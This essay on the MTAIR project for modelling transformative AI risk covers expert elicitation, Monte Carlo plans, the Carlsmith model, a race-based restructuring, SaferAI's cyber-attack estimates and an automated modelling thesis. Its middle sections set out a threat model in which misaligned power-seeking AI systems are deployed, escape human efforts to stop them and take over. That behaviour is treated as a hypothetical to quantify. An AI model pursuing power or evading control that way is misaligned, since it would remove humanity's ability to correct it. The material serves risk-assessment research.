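The only comment under *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is a long set of notes on the model's weaknesses, worded as the team's own. The main weakness is that the model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single quantity. The notes give the example of a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9% when developers give it ten times the computing power. Its error rate has improved in line with the trend. But if the larger model can run a company and the smaller one can only write news articles, its usefulness has jumped. Whether the advance counts as sudden could therefore depend on which of the two is measured. Most of the evidence about scaling came from tests like the one in the example, so it might not reveal a jump in usefulness until HLMI was close.

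Under the post on safety agendas, Cottier asked readers to set out the cruxes for any research agenda they knew, and gave a made-up agenda as an example. One reader did this for their own work on "brain-like AGI safety". They said the work would be useful mainly if the brain's learning algorithms are simple enough to understand, and if people copy those algorithms before building HLMI in some other way. The work aimed either to find a reliable way of setting such a system's motives or to establish that none exists, in which case people could at least discourage that kind of AI.

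Another commenter asked whether the reader was drawn to brain-like AI because it would be easier to align. The reader said no. They had chosen the subject because they thought this kind of AI was fairly likely and few people were preparing for it. They were not convinced that research should concentrate on futures where safety turns out to be easy, since extra work may matter less there. This exchange gave Cottier the kind of information he had said was missing, but only for one agenda.

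Another commenter was writing a series on interpretability, also called transparency research, which Cottier had found hard to model. They had examined seven scenarios in which a breakthrough might help with alignment and concluded that the most promising ones needed nearly perfect versions of techniques that researchers had barely begun to develop.

On LessWrong, a reader of the elicitation post argued that questioning experts was especially urgent in this field, because people rely heavily on expert testimony about AI risk even though it is unclear who the experts are. Another reader pointed the team to CatColab, a collaborative modelling project connected with the Topos Institute, which develops mathematical tools for building and combining models.

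The first of these readers also asked whether the model was available and was told that it was available privately. Manheim and Englander had written in the introduction that they hoped to release the files once the series was complete, "if not publicly, at least on request". Readers could discuss the published diagrams, but they had to ask for the files to try their own numbers, and nobody in these threads reported doing so.

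## Turning the map into probabilities

Manheim and Englander planned the map as the first half of the project. In the second half, they wanted to use it to calculate the rough probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular safety strategy prevents one.

The team would collect the available data and ask experts for the rest, including their views on how the boxes connect. Users could replace any of these estimates with their own, or choose which experts to rely on. The program would then run a Monte Carlo simulation.

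The worked chain from agency to catastrophe used one fixed number at each step, whereas a Monte Carlo simulation uses ranges. In each run, the program draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how quickly computing gets cheaper, and calculates the outcome. If HLMI arrives by 2040 in 3,500 of 10,000 runs, the simulation gives a 35% probability of HLMI by that date. A user could judge a safety strategy by running the simulation with and without it and comparing how often catastrophe follows.

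Manheim and Englander expected some people to reject the results. They thought the model could still help with decisions, for example by showing how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware improves faster than expected.

### Concepts before numbers

In the last post of the series, Manheim explained why the team had not started by asking experts for numbers. Where experts agree on the structure of a problem, a team can ask them to check the diagram and give a range for each box, then average the answers. AI safety experts often disagree about what the terms mean. If researchers mean different things by "HLMI", the average of their dates is not a forecast of any single event. Mesa-optimization is even harder to ask about because specialists dispute its definition. People who are not already worried about it may also be unable to give a useful answer, in which case a survey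 would mostly record the views of those who are.

The team therefore adapted a technique called pile sorting from sociology and anthropology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the choices aloud. The expert can copy a card that belongs in two groups or add one for a missing term. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. The team hoped that comparing sessions would show where experts understand the subject differently.

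Manheim was developing these methods with fellow team members Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble. They had tried the methods within the team but not on outside experts, and had not worked out how to summarise the results except by discussing them at length. They also had to decide who counted as an expert. Someone in AI safety may be the right person to clarify a disputed concept, while a generalist forecaster may be better at giving a numerical estimate.

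Manheim also wanted the model to include "meta-uncertainties", doubts that affect every answer rather than just one box. People may be bad at long-term forecasting in general. The team may have drawn the arrows wrongly, picked misleading comparisons or missed something. These doubts are a reason to have less confidence in the model's results, but it is less clear what to believe instead. Someone who distrusts a 13% estimate could justifiably move to 2% or to 40%, depending on what they would have thought without the model.

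The team was unsure whether the estimates would be worth the effort. Manheim wrote that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than the estimates, and that even the sorting exercises might not teach people much. He wanted to try anyway because anyone who makes a decision about AI already relies on implicit probabilities, and writing them down at least exposes the assumptions.

### The Carlsmith model

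The June 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes software that can take in probability estimates. Its abstract doesn't estimate when HLMI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is.

As part of MTAIR, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Englander built a much smaller model with probabilities in Analytica, which they presented in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). They used an argument that already had probabilities attached, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, rather than filling in the 2021 map.

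The argument concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans and understand their strategic situation. In the version that Martin, Chrisman and Englander used, misaligned systems of this kind cause an existential catastrophe if all of these conditions hold:

1. It is feasible to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that do but still seem useful.
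4. People build and deploy misaligned ones anyway.
5. The misaligned systems are capable of causing a large global catastrophe.
6. People fail to stop them from taking over completely.
7. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely limits it.

Carlsmith treated deployment and large-scale damage as one step, so a user enters six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and the program multiplies them. The usual time frame is "by 2070", but a user can have another date in mind because the date is not used in the calculation.

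The example settings in the article give a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, and the median among the researchers Open Philanthropy had asked to review his report was 9.15%. Multiplying six probabilities magnifies modest differences in each. If all six were equal, each would be about 39% for the example settings, 61% for Carlsmith's estimate and 67% for the reviewers' median.

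Martin, Chrisman and Englander also wanted to include the "outside view", which judges a prediction by how similar predictions or events have turned out. They discussed five comparisons. One suggests danger, because advanced AI would be something like a second intelligent species, and humans have displaced many other species. Failed predictions of extinction, the poor record of futurists and exaggerated forecasts about new technology all suggest scepticism. The fifth is whether this century is likely to be the most important in history, which people have argued both ways.

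A user turns these considerations into a number between 0 and 1 and decides how much weight to give it relative to Carlsmith's argument. Suppose the argument gives 9% and the outside view gives 1%. With three times as much weight on the argument, the weighted average is 7%, and with equal weights it is 5%. In a comment on the article, a team member reported that participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default settings. Averaging is a practical way to handle some of the meta-uncertainties, but the user still has to guess the weights.

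Anyone could run the 2023 model in a web browser, an improvement on files that people had to request. But it covered only a small part of the 2021 plan. It did not calculate when advanced AI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be or how valuable a safety strategy is, and it left out catastrophes that happen without power-seeking AI. The authors hoped to compare several conflicting models but so far had only Carlsmith's.

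The workshop participants noticed some of the missing parts. Even if alignment is hard, some developers might manage it, and their aligned systems could help defend against misaligned ones. Someone estimating the later steps has to imagine worlds with and without such help, and with fast and slow takeoffs, and average over them in their head. The 2021 map had separate parts for takeoff speed and help from early HLMI.

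The authors also hoped that an explicit model would help opponents talk to each other. They cited a long dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after modellers became involved. Specialists could study the options for those existing structures, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe have much less to study.

### Why more uncertainty seemed to lower the risk

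Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely, and a few were reluctant to accept how he divided up the question. Martin, Chrisman and Englander therefore let users replace each single probability with a spread of opinion fitted to the reviewers' answers. Half of the resulting distribution was below 1%, and a tenth was above 15%. When they started from Carlsmith's 5% and increased the uncertainty, the median fell to about 0.75%.

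*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why this is an illusion, and a smaller example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an argument has two steps, each with a probability of 50%, so the result is 25%. Now suppose half of people give each step 10% and half give it 90%. If the two answers are independent, a quarter of the combinations give 1%, half give 9% and a quarter give 81%. The median drops to 9%, but the mean, which is what matters for a decision based on expected harm, is still 25%. If survival instead required several steps to go right, more uncertainty would make catastrophe look more likely.

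The mean stays the same only if the answers are independent, as the model assumes. If everyone who chooses 0.9 for the first step also chooses it for the second, half of the combinations give 81% and half give 1%, so the mean rises to 41%. The authors acknowledged that real answers are probably not independent. A person who expects alignment to be hard may well also expect the response to a misaligned system to fail. The 2021 map represented connections like this with arrows, but the 2023 model did not include them.

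### Changing the structure

An essay entered in an Open Philanthropy competition tested a different assumption. Its author, who had modelling experience in health economics, thought people put far more effort into the numbers in AI risk models than into the structure. In a footnote, the author named MTAIR as the most prominent attempt to do better than multiplying a chain of probabilities, but believed the project had ended after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The Carlsmith model shows that at least some of the work continued.

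Carlsmith's chain has no dates in it, so it cannot represent researchers solving alignment just in time. The essay turns the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and another disaster such as nuclear war or a totalitarian takeover. The dates came from a 2022 survey of the AI risk community. Thousands of simulations of the race kept the probabilities of the individual steps fixed, so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

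The fall came largely from respondents who disagreed with the typical forecast. The median date for a solution to alignment was 2060, slightly later than the median date for catastrophe, between 2054 and 2057. A model that uses only the medians therefore always has alignment arriving too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first, and the simulation allowed for that possibility.

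The result overstates the gain in safety, because some of the lost probability moved to the other disasters. The race also treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk from out-of-control AI, which the author admitted was probably too simple. Even so, one structural change cut the estimate by about a third without changing anyone's opinion about the individual steps. This is a good reason to work on the map before the numbers, as MTAIR did. It is also a reason for caution about any numbers a finished map might produce, since they would depend on many such choices.

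### Small questions or one large one

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried quantification on a narrower subject, cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI. Its *Quantitative AI risk assessment* (2026) describes nine models of such attacks. The method comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies together the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does, and it breaks down the chance of success by the steps of an attack.

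Nine cybersecurity experts provided all the estimates for one of these models. They estimated, for example, how likely an attacker is to complete a certain step with the help of a language model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation combined their estimates, much as MTAIR had planned. Estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

SaferAI defended the use of imperfect numbers with the example of nuclear power. The first large probabilistic study of reactor safety, published in 1975, was heavily criticized, and the US regulator partly rejected it four years later. But the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and such events led to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

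In the comments, a critic addressed as Fabien doubted that the method was better than describing a new AI model to experts and asking how much damage it would do in a year. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. He cited research that supports dividing questions up, but acknowledged that the research was old and that combining the answers poorly could cancel the benefit.

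Kryś also pointed out that a model divided into parts shows where the risk comes from. In SaferAI's results, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges on a system than moving through the network. Attackers with the best AI of late 2025 had more trouble moving through the network. A defender could not learn this from a single figure for total damage.

The critic thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the answers fit together, and the organisers' model doesn't show that disagreement. The model also left out effects that could greatly change the total: attackers may try much harder once attacks become profitable, and defenders may spend more as their losses grow. An expert who answers the large question can take all of this into account.

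Kryś replied that experts who answer a large question may be imagining different scenarios, so their disagreement may not be about the facts. But he had no good counterargument to the idea that these differences might usefully average out, and SaferAI had not tested it. He hoped to use both methods in future and check one against the other.

Neither of them had evidence from a direct comparison. The critic's point about structure is strong on MTAIR's subject, because some of Carlsmith's reviewers objected to how he divided the question, and averaging answers to his six questions cannot represent that objection. But a single large question would not have served MTAIR's purpose, because two people who answer 5% and 50% can't learn from those figures why they disagree.

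Kryś added that SaferAI was taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control. So although the group argued for numbers in cybersecurity, it was cautious about using them on the subject closest to MTAIR's.

### Automation and the problems that remain

The MTAIR team built its map by hand. Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this kind of work. The system first turns a written argument into a hierarchy showing which claims depend on which. It then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network, a diagram like MTAIR's with a table of probabilities behind each box. Meyer tested it on arguments including Carlsmith's and reported that it took minutes to do what had taken people weeks.

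Carlsmith's argument is a fairly easy test because he separated his premises and gave each a probability. Most writing about AI risk does neither. A claim that depends on three others, each either true or false, needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and few essays give any of them. A person or a language model has to fill in the rest, so the result is no longer just the original writer's view. Meyer acknowledged that the extraction was imperfect and the validation preliminary.

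The thesis builds openly on MTAIR. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer discusses the project's achievements and limitations and uses them to argue for automation.

SaferAI also tried using language models in place of the experts. On the scenario that the experts had already estimated, the models gave probabilities fairly similar to theirs but more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that this could become circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system they are meant to assess.

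The workshop paper mostly concerns the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control, but many of the problems it describes also apply to MTAIR. One is that the number of possible correlations grows quickly as quantities are added. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, Carlsmith's six probabilities form 15, and ten quantities form 45. Most current models treat all the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the paper. Estimating the correlations would add numbers that nobody knows well.

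Participants increasingly agreed that the field would need several models with different structures. If the same safety measure helps most in all of them, that may be enough for a decision, even if their estimates of the total risk differ. This approach is closer to the competing models that Martin, Chrisman and Englander hoped for than to the single connected map of 2021.

Checking the models is harder because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could measure how much AI helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate. They could test some of the hardware inputs on MTAIR's map in a similar way, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the map's questions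 about takeover.

The paper cites neither MTAIR nor Carlsmith's report among its 63 references, although it deals with many of the difficulties that Manheim had described in the elicitation post.
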